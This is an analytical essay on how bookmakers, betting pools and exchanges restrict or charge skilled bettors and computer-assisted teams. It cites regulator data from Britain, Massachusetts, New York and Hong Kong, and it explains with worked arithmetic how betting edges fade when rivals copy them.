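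Bookmakers sometimes pick the wrong people. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for September record Fanatics admitting to mistakes, and BetMGM saying that it had resolved the cases of casual bettors caught up in its analysis. But a bookmaker has good reason to act before it is sure. Suppose a casual customer loses 4.5% of everything staked and a skilled one wins 5%. If both stake the same amount, restricting a suspicious customer pays once the chance that they are skilled exceeds 47%. If a skilled customer would stake ten times as much as a casual one, the threshold falls to

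0.045 / (0.045 + 10 × 0.05) = 8.3%.

At that threshold, restricting 12 suspicious customers to stop one skilled bettor breaks even.

### Five months of betting against the average

Kaunitz and colleagues learned from experience how quickly bookmakers act. Their strategy took the inverse of the average odds as a first estimate of a result's chance, then subtracted an allowance for the bookmakers' margin. Past matches implied an allowance of 0.034 for home wins, 0.037 for away wins and 0.057 for draws. To leave room for profit they used 0.05 throughout, and bet when

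best odds on offer > 1 / (1/average odds − 0.05).

If the average odds on a home win are 2.00, the best odds must exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.22. The home team's estimated chance of winning is 0.50 − 0.034 = 46.6%. A bet at 2.22 therefore has an expected profit of about 3.5%, while the same bet at the average odds has an expected loss of 6.8%.

Their ten-year simulation used closing odds, which a bettor can't count on getting, so they recorded the changing odds on 31,074 matches from September 2015 to February 2016 and simulated bets placed one to five hours before kick-off. These returned 9.9% over 6,994 bets. They then tried paper trading, in which a person checked each bookmaker's site before noting down an imaginary bet. About 30% of the odds had already changed by then, and the return fell to 5.5%. The strategy had stayed profitable when 30% of the simulated bets were discarded at random,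 but in practice the losses may not be random, because the most generous odds may well change first.

From April to September 2016 the researchers bet real money, normally $50 at a time, and made $957.50 on 265 bets. They report a return of 8.5%, which implies an average stake of about $42.50, perhaps because bookmakers had already reduced some of the stakes. The restrictions began within weeks or months (the paper gives both). Bookmakers held bets for manual inspection, refused them or offered to take less, and the researchers gave up. William Hill would accept about $24 on one bet, Interwetten $11.11 on another, Betway $10.45 and Sportingbet $1.25.

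The bookmakers had lost less than $1,000 in total, and the record was too short to rule out luck. But every bet was at odds well above the average, by at least 11% in the example above, so simply comparing the odds with other bookmakers' prices would have exposed the strategy. Someone with an original model would probably last longer, because their bets would look ordinary until the closing price started to move in their favor.

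### How many accounts do bookmakers restrict?

The largest set of figures comes from Britain, where the Gambling Commission asked some of the biggest online operators about accounts active in 2024. *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (Rhodes, 2025), written by the Commission's chief executive, reports that these operators had restricted 643,779 of 14,923,840 accounts, or 4.31%, for commercial reasons.

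| Restriction | What it does | Share of all active accounts | Share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake limit | Caps bets at a percentage of the normal maximum | 2.68% | 62.17% |
| Closure | Ends the account | 2.23% | 51.69% |
| Withdrawal of betting | Leaves the account open but accepts no bets | 0.83% | 19.15% |
| Market ban | Blocks certain markets, such as horse racing | 0.25% | 5.72% |

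The last column adds up to well over 100% because many accounts had more than one restriction, often a stake limit followed by closure.

**Stake limits** are usually severe. Almost 59% of the limited accounts could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum, and 22% could bet no more than a hundredth. These shares are approximate because the published bands add up to 101.6%. A customer with a 5% edge who stakes £1,000 costs the bookmaker £50 per bet on average, but only 50p if limited to a hundredth of that stake.

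The share of bettors who report restrictions is far higher than the Commission's 4.31%. In a survey of almost 10,000 people, described in Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise*, 31.9% said a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past year. The figures are compatible, because the Commission counted accounts and the survey counted people. If each account had an independent 4.31% chance of restriction, someone with nine accounts would have about a one-in-three chance of having at least one restricted. People who answer a racing newspaper's survey are also likely to be keener bettors than most.

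The Commission also asked which accounts were in profit over their lifetime. The answer was 46.78% of restricted accounts, against 25.42% of all active accounts. Those percentages can be turned around to show how likely a winning account was to face a restriction:

- About 301,000 restricted accounts were in profit, out of 3.79 million accounts in profit altogether. That is 7.9%.
- About 343,000 restricted accounts were not in profit, out of 11.13 million. That is 3.1%.

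Accounts in profit were about 2.6 times as likely as other accounts to face a restriction, but 92% of them had none. Past profit alone explains little about which customers bookmakers restrict. This fits with bookmakers judging customers by the odds they take, since most people who are ahead have been lucky and will probably lose the money back. Some skilled bettors also start with a losing run, and if a bookmaker closes their account before they recover, the account ends at a loss. However, the figures count each account equally, however much it won, so bookmakers may still have restricted most of the accounts with large winnings.

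In Massachusetts, operators had limited 0.64% of accounts in December 2024. The British rate for stake limits alone was four times as high, but the two aren't directly comparable because Massachusetts asked about every registered customer, which would include people who no longer bet, while Britain counted only active accounts. The limits were similarly strict in both places. About 82% of limited accounts in Massachusetts could stake less than half the default amount, compared with about 88% in Britain.

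Six months later, the regulator asked for new data on the same accounts. Most limits hadn't changed, even for customers whose record against the closing price had changed substantially. A bettor may therefore remain restricted after their edge has faded, so a limit is poor evidence of current skill.

### Should a bookmaker have to take the bet?

Operators say that limiting a few customers lets them offer better terms to everyone else. BetMGM told the Massachusetts hearing that it could offer competitive odds because it limited a small minority, and FanDuel said that limiting some customers let it offer its range of markets and higher limits for most others. The argument makes economic sense, because a bookmaker that keeps 4.5% of what casual customers stake would keep only 3.6% overall if bettors with a 5% edge staked a tenth of all the money. To recover the difference, it would have to offer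 everyone worse odds.

The minutes, which give no figures, paraphrase FanDuel's representative, Cory Fox, as adding that operators' revenue "plummeted" in Australia and Spain after those countries tried to restrain limits on customers. Operators also resist explaining their decisions. DraftKings argued that more detailed disclosures would help customers evade its controls.

Bettors and their allies answered that bookmakers advertise a contest anyone can win, then turn away people who are good at it. Richard Schuetz of Bettors Voice, which represents bettors, compared this to an art auction that bans buyers who know about art. The regulator's data support part of the complaint. Customers with raised limits were far more likely to have VIP status, which brings perks and a personal host, and very few limited customers had it. David Hill, a writer and podcaster, said bettors were going back to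 offshore bookmakers after regulated ones limited them.

The British regulator agrees with bookmakers that they may limit customers' bets. Rhodes writes that no law obliges a bookmaker to accept a bet, and that being a successful bettor is not a protected characteristic in discrimination law. But he wants bookmakers to tell customers how, when and why they might face restrictions. *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed*, a commentary by the law firm Wiggin, argues that a bookmaker can withhold its reasons without treating customers unfairly, especially if it has warned them that restrictions are possible.

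In Massachusetts, the Gaming Commission's *205 CMR* requires operators to have procedures for giving a limited customer "timely notice", a specific reason for the limit and a list of the markets affected. *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You’ll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that commissioners approved the rule unanimously in February 2026 and interpret "timely" as within 48 hours. The rule took effect on 1 June 2026 and also covers customers whom operators had already limited.

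In the early notices, bookmakers named a type of behaviour but not the bets that had made them suspicious. Parameter, a news site, reports that some bookmakers appear to be closing accounts instead of sending notices, and that the regulator has confirmed the rule doesn't cover closures.

### Betting through other people

A restricted bettor can keep betting through someone else's account, a practice older than online betting. An English High Court judgment, *Alan David Solomon v Alan Spence*, describes a man who placed bets for successful gamblers whom bookmakers no longer wanted as customers. He misled the bookmakers by opening bank accounts under pseudonyms, and he bet in cash.

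A current London case concerns the same practice on a much larger scale. Ryan Dudfield is suing his former associate Tony Bloom, the founder of Starlizard, for $17.5 million, which Dudfield says is his share of a betting syndicate's profits. Massey (2025), in *Albion chairman sued over '£600m gambling syndicate'*, reports his allegation that Bloom placed bets through accounts in the name of George Cottrell, a former aide to the politician Nigel Farage. Dudfield also alleges that "footballers, sportsmen and businessmen" lent their accounts for a share of the winnings, according to Racing Post's *High Court case alleges Tony Bloom's betting empire makes £600m a year*. The £600 million figure is Dudfield's, and no court has tested it.

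According to Bloom's defence, as reported in Edinburgh Evening News' *Finances settled* (2026), Dudfield introduced Cottrell to Starlizard in February 2022. Bloom and Cottrell then agreed to split the winnings from one account at the bookmaker Sportsbet.io, with 7% going to Dudfield. Either Bloom or Cottrell was to keep 60%, but it is unclear from the wording which. At least 40% of the winnings would therefore have gone to people other than Bloom, which would be a high price for access to a bookmaker.

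There appears to have been no trial, ruling or settlement in the case. *Conservative Donor Is Major Player in Gambling Syndicate* (Haynes, 2026) reported new allegations from the court documents as recently as September 2026.

Dudfield is said to have introduced Bloom to a "whale", someone who bets very large sums. Judging by the Massachusetts data, such a person's account would be valuable to a syndicate because bookmakers raise the limits of customers who don't beat the closing price. A heavy gambler with a poor record can therefore place large bets without looking unusual. The account starts to look suspicious if the syndicate's bets keep beating the closing price. Bookmakers can also look for accounts that make the same bets at about the same time, which may be how Fanatics identified its "network of restricted users".

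Rhodes worries that restrictions encourage people to use several accounts, because this weakens the controls that bookmakers use to prevent crime and detect match-fixing.

### Paying winners for information

Pinnacle takes the opposite approach, accepting syndicates' bets and learning from them. Losing to a good forecaster becomes a cost of setting accurate prices.

A bookmaker can save money by accepting a skilled customer's bet and using it to correct its odds. Suppose it offers odds of 1.95 on each team in a match, but one team has a 55% chance of winning. A skilled bettor who stakes $1,000 on that team has an expected profit of $72.50, because 0.55 × 1.95 = 1.0725. If the bookmaker left its odds alone and other well-informed bettors staked another $20,000, it would lose a further $1,450 on average. If it instead recognises the first bettor's skill and cuts the odds to 1.77, a bet on the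 team loses about 2.7% on average, so the others have no reason to place it and the bookmaker avoids the $1,450 loss.

In practice, a single bet rarely reveals the true chance that precisely, so the bookmaker must learn from many. It can limit its losses while it learns by setting the same low maximum stake for everyone when it is unsure of a price, then raising the maximum as the price settles.

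Prime Sports, a small American bookmaker, told the Massachusetts hearing that it works in a similar way. Its executive chairman, Joe Brennan, said that any customer can bet the posted maximum and that the company may change its price after a skilled customer bets. He said the largest bookmakers don't do this because they make their money from bets that combine several predictions, and because they offer too many markets to watch every price as it changes. Prime Sports offers fewer of these combined bets because its customers aren't interested in them.

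Bookmakers that limit winners can still learn from them. Fox told the hearing that FanDuel accepts small bets from limited customers and learns about their betting patterns. A $10 bet from a proven winner may reveal which side they favour almost as well as a $1,000 bet, and the bookmaker risks a hundredth as much.

Small bets are less reliable evidence of what a bettor believes, though. The Computer Group once bet on a team it expected to lose against the spread so that it could get better terms on the opponent. A bettor who knows that a bookmaker watches their $10 bets can try the same trick for little money. At Pinnacle or Prime Sports, a misleading bet large enough to move the price is more likely to be expensive.

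## How do betting pools and exchanges treat winners?

Unlike a bookmaker, a betting pool keeps the same share of the stakes whoever wins, so it has reason to welcome a skilled customer who bets heavily. The Hong Kong Jockey Club at first welcomed Benter. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the year after he won about $3 million, a salesperson from the club phoned his office, called him one of its best customers and asked how the club could help. Benter asked to place his bets electronically, and the club installed a terminal that let him bet much more. The club also had a public reason to want more betting, because its surplus goes to charity and the government.

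### From favoured customer to suspended account

The club changed its mind in 1997. About a month before Britain handed Hong Kong back to China, Benter's team won the club's Triple Trio jackpot. The club normally put such winners in front of television cameras, but it didn't publicise this one. Benter and Woods had broken no law, but their winnings came from ordinary racegoers, who might have stopped betting if they learned that foreign computer teams were taking millions out of the pools.

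On 14 June the club suspended both teams' telephone accounts, saying it had acted to "protect the interests of the general betting public". Benter's $50 million that season was about 0.5% of what Hong Kong bet in a year, too little for most racegoers to notice in their own results. The club was probably more worried about what racegoers would think if they found out.

The suspension didn't cover betting in person. That autumn Benter rented a ground-floor hotel room opposite a betting shop and filled it with laptops, blank betting slips and a 50-pound printer. His office sent a list of bets 15 minutes before each race. Eight minutes before the start, he carried about 80 printed slips across the road and fed them into a betting terminal until it closed. Other teams did the same around the city, while Woods sent people to the racecourse with bags of cash. Benter's method was almost as profitable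 as his old one, and the club kept exchanging his vouchers for cheques.

In November 2001 Benter spent HK$1.6 million on another Triple Trio and won about $16 million. He had avoided the biggest prizes since 1997 for fear of angering the club, and he left this one unclaimed so that it would go to a charitable trust. Before the end of the year the club lifted the telephone ban without warning. The gift may have helped, but the club was also publishing data that helped customers imitate the syndicates and starting to let them bet over the internet, so a ban on two teams' phone calls probably made less sense.

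### Charging computer teams more

The Hong Kong Jockey Club now manages computer teams mainly through prices. Its racing turnover was about $17.3 billion in the 2023–24 season, and Thoroughbred Daily News' *Computer Assisted Wagering* reports that the teams supplied about 13% of it. Their share was about 15% in the Quinella, a bet on the first two horses in either order. Michael Fitzsimons, the club's executive director of racing products, considers this a good balance.

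The **host fee** is the share of each bet that a racecourse operator charges an outside betting company for access to its pools. The most the company can rebate to the bettor is roughly the takeout minus the host fee. On the Triple Trio, the club charges computer teams a 19% fee out of a 25% takeout, which leaves at most 6% for a rebate. Fitzsimons expects the actual rebate to be between zero and 3%. The club charges more for harder bets because a computer's advantage over a person grows with the number of possible combinations.

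Fitzsimons says the teams' turnover fell by about 8% in 2023–24 as their fees went up, but the club's income from them rose by 2%. The club therefore earned about 11% more on each dollar the teams bet. This is only one season, and other things may have affected turnover, but the result suggests the club had been charging too little.

The club also cuts the teams off about 15 seconds before the start. It can let them bet that late because its pools are large, so a given bet moves the odds less. Fitzsimons told a conference in 2024 that professionals are "welcome and necessary" (South China Morning Post, 2024), but he also called late changes in the odds a "terrible customer experience".

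In Thoroughbred Daily News' *Engelbrecht-Bresges*, Winfried Engelbrecht-Bresges, who runs the club, suggests charging a higher takeout on bets placed in the closing seconds rather than blocking them. He refuses to offer fixed odds on racing, partly because some customers would always win and the club would then have to decide whether to limit or exclude them.

### How a rebate turns a loss into a profit

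American racecourses have charged computer teams much less. **Computer-assisted wagering** (CAW) is the industry's name for high-volume betting by teams whose software places bets far faster than a person could. The leading American tracks typically charge host fees of 6% to 8% for these teams, which leaves room for large rebates.

Marshall Gramm, an economist and professional gambler, gives the example of New York's superfecta, a bet on the first four horses in the correct order. The takeout is 24%, and teams often receive a 17% rebate. Suppose a team stakes $100 on combinations that are on average 1.2 times as likely to win as the crowd's money implies.

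- The expected payout is $100 × 0.76 × 1.2 = $91.20, a loss of $8.80.
- The rebate adds $17, which turns the loss into a profit of $8.20.

An ordinary bettor with the same forecasts would lose the $8.80. Someone who bet $100 across the combinations in the same proportions as the crowd would lose $24, or only $7 with the team's rebate.

If t is the takeout and h the host fee, a bettor without a rebate breaks even on combinations that are 1/(1 − t) times as likely to win as the crowd's money implies. With the largest possible rebate, the figure falls to

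1 + h/(1 − t).

| Pool | Takeout | Host fee | Break-even ratio without a rebate | Break-even ratio with the largest rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win pool, typical American fee | 17% | 7% | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| New York superfecta | 24% | 7% | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Hong Kong Triple Trio | 25% | 19% | 1.33 | 1.25 |

Moving from the win pool to the superfecta makes breaking even much harder for an ordinary bettor but barely affects the team. When the crowd underestimates a superfecta combination's chances by a factor of 1.09 to 1.32, only bettors with rebates can profit. This helps explain Gramm's finding that teams dominate the most expensive pools. He wants tracks to cut the takeout but not the host fee. That would shrink the rebates and leave casual customers with more money.

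The racecourse owners also own some of the companies that serve these teams. Elite Turf Club's *Public Questions Regarding Computer Assisted Wagering* (2024), a letter to California's racing regulator, states that 1/ST Racing, whose tracks include Santa Anita, owns 80% of Elite and the New York Racing Association owns the other 20%. Elite has between 12 and 20 customers at a time, and each must bet at least $20 million a year.

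The largest winning bettors can get special terms. According to Thoroughbred Daily News' *Update on CAW in California*, a customer of the betting service Elite, known as Elite 17, bet $63.4 million at the Del Mar track in 2024. That was 46% of everything Elite's customers bet there, and Elite 17 paid a lower rate than the others. A second team, Elite 2, had a similar deal in 2021 but later declined one that required a seven-figure payment in advance. By 2023 its betting at Del Mar had dropped by more than $32 million.

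### What the other customers lose

Elite's letter includes a calculation of how much its customers cost other bettors. Suppose computer teams stake $20,000 in a $100,000 pool with a 20% takeout, and get back 90 cents per dollar before rebates. The pool pays out $80,000, of which the teams collect $18,000. The other bettors share $62,000 on stakes of $80,000, so they lose 22.5% instead of 20%.

In general, if the teams supply a share c of the pool and get back r per dollar, the others get back

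(1 − t − cr)/(1 − c)

per dollar. The table shows how much they lose at a 20% takeout.

| Teams' share of the pool | Others' loss if teams get back 90 cents per dollar | Others' loss if teams get back $1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| 20% | 22.5% | 26.3% |
| 40% | 26.7% | 36.7% |

Elite says that Santa Anita aims to keep the teams' share of betting at about 20% and their return not much above 90%. Some Elite customers get back more than $1.05 per dollar in some pools, but the last column is an extreme case because it assumes that all the teams together do as well. A high share is more realistic, but the teams' share in Ohio, at close to 40%, is well above the 25% or so at which Bill Nader, head of the Thoroughbred Owners of California, thinks the damage starts.

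Elite argues that if its customers left, the next-best bettors would win instead. That is partly true, but the next-best bettors would probably win less, because bettors without large rebates can profit only from larger errors in the odds.

The cost also varies from race to race. Santa Anita checked a random sample of races and found several in which the computer teams lost every bet, which raised the payout to everyone who had picked the winner. This makes it hard for any one customer to show a loss. In October 2025 the bettor Ryan Dickey sued several companies, including Churchill Downs and the New York association, accusing them of conspiring with computer teams to defraud other bettors, according to Daily Racing Form. By September 2026 there were seven plaintiffs. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the bettors couldn't show an identifiable loss (Conneller,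 2026, *Churchill Downs, NYRA Fight ‘Rigged’ Horse Betting Pools RICO Lawsuit*). Elite's arithmetic supports the claim that ordinary customers lose as a group, but it can't be used to work out how much any one of them lost.

### New York slows the computers down

Customers complain most about late changes in the odds. Suppose a bettor thinks a horse has a 25% chance and backs it at 4-to-1, expecting to gain 25% on average. If the odds then fall to 8-to-5, the same bet loses 35% on average.

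Most computer teams don't bet until the horses are entering the starting gate, because they want to calculate the final payouts, including the effect of their own bets (Matt Hegarty, 2026, *NYRA sets date for implementation of further computer-assisted wagering restrictions*). In Santa Anita's sample, they supplied 17% of the money in the win pools but 43% of the money that arrived in the last minute. The betting system then takes roughly 13 to 17 seconds to show the final odds, so customers may see the odds fall while the horses are running, which can look like betting after the start.

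The New York Racing Association (NYRA), which runs Saratoga, Belmont Park and Aqueduct, acted first. In July 2021 it stopped computer teams from betting in the win pool during the last few minutes. Hegarty (2021) reported in *NYRA puts restrictions on win pool for computer-assisted wagering programs* that the teams left that pool entirely and that the pool shrank by about 12% per race. Total betting stayed at $2.01 million per race, though several unusually big racing days may have hidden a small fall.

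NYRA announced wider limits in December 2025. Reports disagree about when they began and how long before the start they apply, but NYRA's own statement, McKenna (2026), in *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity*, sets out the rules:

- In the win pool, computer teams must stop two minutes before the scheduled start, as they have since 2021. (Hegarty's report from that year gave three minutes.)
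- In most other pools, they must stop one minute before it.
- Two bets that cover several races, the Late Pick 5 and the Pick 6, remain closed to them.

The new limits took effect on 5 February 2026. NYRA suspended them the next day for technical work (Hegarty, 2026, *NYRA temporarily suspends CAW restrictions*), and they resumed on 11 February. NYRA defines computer-assisted wagering as more than six bets per second, so a team can keep betting after the cut-off if it slows to six or fewer.

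The computer teams' share of NYRA's betting fell from 20–22% to 12–13%. NYRA's chief executive, David O'Rourke, says in Thoroughbred Daily News' *With Guardrails In Place, CAW Play At NYRA Has Fallen* that late volatility in the exacta, a bet on the first two horses in order, fell by 45% to 50%. He says total betting fell by 8% to 10%, depending on the month. NYRA also stood to lose money as a part-owner of Elite.

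Less volatile odds aren't necessarily more accurate. Daily Racing Form reports that the remaining teams now place most of their bets just before the cut-off, so some of the movement in the odds happens earlier. This still helps other customers, who can see the new odds before they bet, but it also shows rivals what the teams think. O'Rourke says betting fell most in pools where the public can see the odds, possibly because teams don't want to reveal their opinions.

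Most of the decline came from two of about 20 teams. Daily Racing Form reports that both left the pools completely, but O'Rourke says no team has.

Results improved as the year went on. The table compares three periods in 2026 with 2025, using figures from Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules*, Angst (2026) in *Dollars & Sense*, and Daily Racing Form's *Saratoga 2026* (2026).

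| Period | Computer teams | Other customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February to 28 May | −48.4% | −2.6% | About −12% |
| Belmont Stakes festival, 3–7 June | −44.7% | +12.7% | +1.1% |
| Saratoga, 3 July to 7 September | −24.2% | +10.2% | +3.5% |

The first total is calculated from the changes for the two groups, assuming the teams started with 21% of the betting. Horse Racing Nation reports a fall of only 3.4%, which doesn't fit its own figures for the two groups.

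In the spring, other customers' betting fell only slightly less than betting across the American market, so there was little sign that the limits had attracted anyone. The results at Saratoga were more encouraging, as computer teams bet $41 million less but everyone else bet about $72 million more. If NYRA earned a 7% fee on the computer teams' bets, the drop in their betting lost it about $2.9 million, which it would have recovered by earning 4 cents on each extra dollar that other customers bet.

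The limits may not explain all of the increase in betting. Saratoga held the same number of races as in the comparable period of 2025, but better weather allowed 206 of them to be run on turf, up from 176. Turf races had larger fields, which tend to attract more betting.

### Excluding winners or taxing their profits

A French betting pool has also excluded some of its strongest bettors. On 1 August 2024 its operator, PMU, barred large international players from the Quinté+, a bet on the first five horses that also pays smaller prizes for near misses. The takeout was 37.85%, so to break even, a bettor without a rebate had to find combinations 1.6 times as likely to win as the crowd's bets implied.

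PMU's director, Emmanuelle Malecaze-Doublet, said that the French winners of one big race received about €640,000 and would have received €1.2 million without the international players. For that to be true, the international players' share of the winning tickets must have been far larger than their share of the stakes. If they had supplied 20% of the money, they would have needed about 57% of the winning tickets. But her examples come from races that those players got right. When they get a race wrong, their lost stakes increase the other bettors' payouts, so the average benefit of excluding them is smaller.

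Unnamed sources told Thoroughbred Daily News that PMU makes large international players give up any winnings beyond what they stake, which would leave the rebate as their only profit.

Betfair, the betting exchange, lets winners keep betting but charges them more. It introduced a 20% "premium charge" in September 2008 and later raised it to as much as 60% of gross winnings. Horse Racing Nation's *Betfair to charge big bettors more* reports that the higher rates applied to customers with lifetime profits above £250,000, bets in more than 1,000 markets, and commission below 40% of their gross profit. Betfair said that the original charge covered the cost of serving its most successful customers and that the increase would protect smaller ones.

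In January 2025 Betfair replaced the premium charge with an "Expert Fee" based on gross profit over the previous 52 weeks. Customers who make less than £25,000 pay nothing extra, according to Racing Post's *Betfair to introduce new commission system for 2025*. The rate is 20% between £25,000 and £100,000, and 40% above that. A customer whose edge has faded therefore stops paying within a year or so, whereas liability for the premium charge depended on lifetime profits.

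A charge on profits leaves forecasters with a reason to correct small errors in the price, but a high takeout removes that reason. If Betfair took 40% of a customer's profit, a 5% edge would shrink to 3%, but any bet that was profitable before the charge would still be profitable after it.

### Do computer teams help or harm a pool?

Fitzsimons argues that professionals make prices more accurate, "which is good for everyone". His example is the Hong Kong horse Romantic Warrior, which paid 2.80 per unit staked in Australia's 2023 Cox Plate. He estimates that it would have paid 1.80 at most if only local customers had bet. By that estimate, professionals raised the payout by at least 55% by betting on other horses. But their bets also shortened the odds for customers who backed those horses. More accurate prices benefit people who follow the crowd and hurt those who disagree with it for good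 reasons. Ordinary customers as a group still lose whenever the professionals do better than the average bettor.

The teams' money matters more clearly to the tracks. Thoroughbred Daily News' *State of the Industry* estimates that computer teams supplied 20% to 30% of the $11.8 billion bet on American racing in 2025, and that only about $8 billion would remain without them. The $8 billion estimate holds only if nobody else would bet more after the teams left, and Saratoga's results give some reason to doubt that. Angst notes that a track also usually earns less from a dollar bet by a computer team than from a dollar bet by an ordinary customer, because of the rebate.

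Some evidence suggests that the teams drive other bettors away, but it is weak. Betting on American races fell by 23% between 2000 and 2025, while computer betting grew to billions of dollars. But legal sports betting also spread across the country after 2018 and would have drawn customers away from racing even without the teams.

Both sides agree that the teams need ordinary customers, since a smaller pool limits what a team can win. The teams would all benefit if they all took less and ordinary customers kept betting. But a single team that holds back mostly leaves the money to its 20 or so rivals, so the operator has to impose any restraint.

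## How do rivals copy an advantage, and how fast does it fade?

Benter's edge would probably have shrunk even if every operator had gone on accepting his bets. In his 1994 paper, he predicted that the market would become efficient, meaning nobody could beat the odds by enough to profit, if many more people bet by computer or if someone published good ratings of the horses. Computer teams have since multiplied, and the Hong Kong Jockey Club now publishes much of the data they need. Benter was still winning in 2018, but he told Bloomberg Businessweek that "there is a golden age for a particular market", which lasts while few computer teams are betting.

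Rivals can follow a team's bets, hire its staff, read its published method or make the same discovery on their own. An edge can also shrink because ordinary bettors improve or because the thing being forecast changes. All of these have happened in betting, often at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

### Following the bets

The easiest way to copy a forecaster is to copy the bets. The Jockey Club colour-coded its odds boards to show big swings in the money on a horse, so that racegoers could see which horses the syndicates were backing. Shane Dye, a former jockey who rode in Hong Kong for eight years, explains in Idol Horse, a racing publication, that if a team bets too early, the lamps on the board light up, the public follows, and the extra money cuts the team's payout. This gives the teams another reason to bet at the last moment. Dye's example is a horse called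 Akashvani, which stood at more than 40-to-1 in early betting, started at 17-to-1 and won.

Followers who wait for more accurate odds have little time left to bet. *To What Extent do Investors in a Financial Market Anchor Their Judgments?* (Johnson, Liu and Schnytzer, 2009) compared Hong Kong odds at three times for 4,246 races between September 2000 and October 2006. On Benter's pseudo-R² scale, the odds scored 0.1313 at midnight before the races, 0.1495 five minutes before the start and 0.1602 at the close. More than a third of the improvement since midnight came in the last five minutes.

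Bookmakers copy each other too. Hegarty and Whelan report that bookmakers such as Pinnacle, which learn from syndicates' bets, sell their probabilities to bookmakers that restrict winning bettors. The buyers have cut spending on their own odds research, and their Asian handicap odds largely follow those of bookmakers like Pinnacle. When a syndicate bets on one bookmaker's mistake, other bookmakers may therefore correct it too.

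### Staff who leave

Woods kept the first copy of Benter's model when the partners split in 1986 and soon made money with it. Employees later moved back and forth between the two teams.

After Woods died in 2008, his children kept his Hong Kong operation going, but other team members started their own businesses. Former employees, including his protégé Paul Longmuir, also founded Phoenix, a sports betting company headquartered in Malta. In 2010 a unit of RIT Capital Partners, an investment trust chaired by Jacob Rothschild, invested £9 million in Phoenix. The unit sold its stake in 2016 for about four times as much, a return of roughly 26% a year. Ranogajec, who had worked with both Woods and Benter, credits Benter's pioneering work for a substantial part of his success.

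These careers are good evidence that people take a method with them when they leave a team. They are weaker evidence of how much the original teams lost to the copying, because many of the copiers bet in other markets. Phoenix bet on sports, and Ranogajec bet on racing pools around the world. Someone who leaves with a good method has a reason to try it where nobody else is using it.

### Publishing the method

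Benter's paper became a manual for later computer bettors, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Yet his $50 million season came in 1996–97, about three years after the paper appeared. The paper explained how to combine a model with the odds, but a reader still had to collect the data, find good factors and raise the money to bet.

The Jockey Club later put its race records on its website, where Silverman (2012) downloaded 2,973 races for *A Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Horse Racing*. Benter's typists had needed nine months to enter results from yearbooks. Silverman fitted a model of each horse's speed to races from September 2005 to the end of 2008, combined it with the public's odds, and tested it on the 2009 races. The horse predicted to run fastest won 21.63% of the time, compared with 7% to 12.5% for a horse picked at random.

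Silverman's model rated 3,323 of the 8,618 runners as good value, but betting a dollar on each would still have lost 12.15%. Given the 18% takeout he reports, those horses were about 1.07 times as likely to win as the crowd's bets implied, but they needed to be 1.22 times as likely for the bets to break even. The model was also almost certainly too optimistic, since it rated 39% of runners as good value.

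Later work on the same races had better results. Silverman and Suchard, in *Predicting Horse Race Winners Through a Regularized Conditional Logistic Regression with Frailty*, trained a different model on four years of Hong Kong results and simulated bets on a fifth. They report a higher return than any other published method. *Winning the Race* also found a small simulated profit, although its model picked winners only marginally more often than always backing the favourite would have. Both profits have the usual weaknesses of simulated betting. Together, the three results suggest that a published method and free data do not guarantee a profit.

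### When several teams like the same horse

Teams can also arrive at the same bet independently. Dye says the computer teams like horses that are likely to lead from an outside starting position, and horses wearing blinkers for the first time. He expects the odds on such a likely leader to fall from 10-to-1 to about 6-to-1 by the start. He also says many of the models share principles that go back to Woods and Benter, so it is impossible to tell how much of the agreement is independent.

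The effect on profits is the same either way. Take Benter's example of a horse with a 6% chance, on which the public has bet $4,150 in a $100,000 pool. Each extra dollar would return $1.20 on average at the current odds. Suppose that N teams all know this, each chooses its most profitable stake, and each correctly allows for the others. Their bets then multiply the money on the horse by z, where

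Nz² − 1.2(N − 1)z − 1.2 = 0.

The edge left after everyone has bet is 1.2/z − 1. (This ignores the small addition that the bets make to the pool.)

| Teams | Edge left | Expected profit, all teams | Expected profit per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | $38 | $38 |
| 2 | 6.1% | $33 | $17 |
| 5 | 2.9% | $20 | $4 |
| 20 | 0.8% | $6 | $0.32 |

With a single rival, the first team loses more than half its profit, even though the teams' combined profit barely falls. Profits fall further if the teams don't allow for each other and each bets about $396, as it would if it were alone. If two teams do this, the edge falls to 0.8%, and if three do, they all lose 6.7% on average.

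This danger is greatest when everyone bets in the last few seconds, because no team can see the others' bets in time to respond. Benter told Bloomberg Businessweek that he watches the odds change just before a race, as all the computer teams bet at once, and is amazed he can still win.

### Has the Hong Kong crowd improved?

Benter's score for the public's final odds was 0.1218, from races between 1986 and 1993. Johnson and colleagues found a much higher score, 0.1602, for 2000 to 2006. This is also higher than the 0.1396 Benter got by combining his model with the odds. The later calculation also included each horse's starting position, but the reported statistics imply that this added only about 0.0001.

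A bigger problem with the comparison is that the two samples may have had different mixes of Hong Kong's two racecourses. The final odds scored 0.1775 at Sha Tin but only 0.1261 at Happy Valley, a gap larger than the apparent improvement between the two periods. About a third of the later races were at Happy Valley. If a larger share of Benter's races were there, the change in mix would explain some of the increase. Even if all of his races were at Happy Valley, a small improvement of 0.0043 would remain, though the size and quality of the fields may have changed as well. The odds probably became more accurate, but these figures don't show by how much.

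It is also unclear who made the odds more accurate. The final odds include the computer teams' own money, so they would have improved even if ordinary racegoers had learned nothing. A South China Morning Post column reported that the share of runners starting at 99-1 or longer rose from under 8% to just over 11% in two seasons, which could mean that the crowd was getting better at ruling out hopeless horses. But the share had been above 10% in 2010–11, so the rise may not be a trend, and the computer teams could have caused it.

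Some mistakes persisted despite all this attention. The Jockey Club announces starting positions the day before a race, and racing publications discuss them at length. Yet Johnson and colleagues found that the final odds at Sha Tin overstated the chances of horses starting near the inside rail. They think bettors were still influenced by the previous meeting, which was usually at Happy Valley, where the bends are tighter and an inside start helps more. Their estimate implies that a horse in the outermost of 14 positions was about 9% more likely to win than its odds suggested, compared with one in the middle. A bettor needs an error of about 20% to overcome a 17% takeout, so nobody could profit by betting on this error alone.

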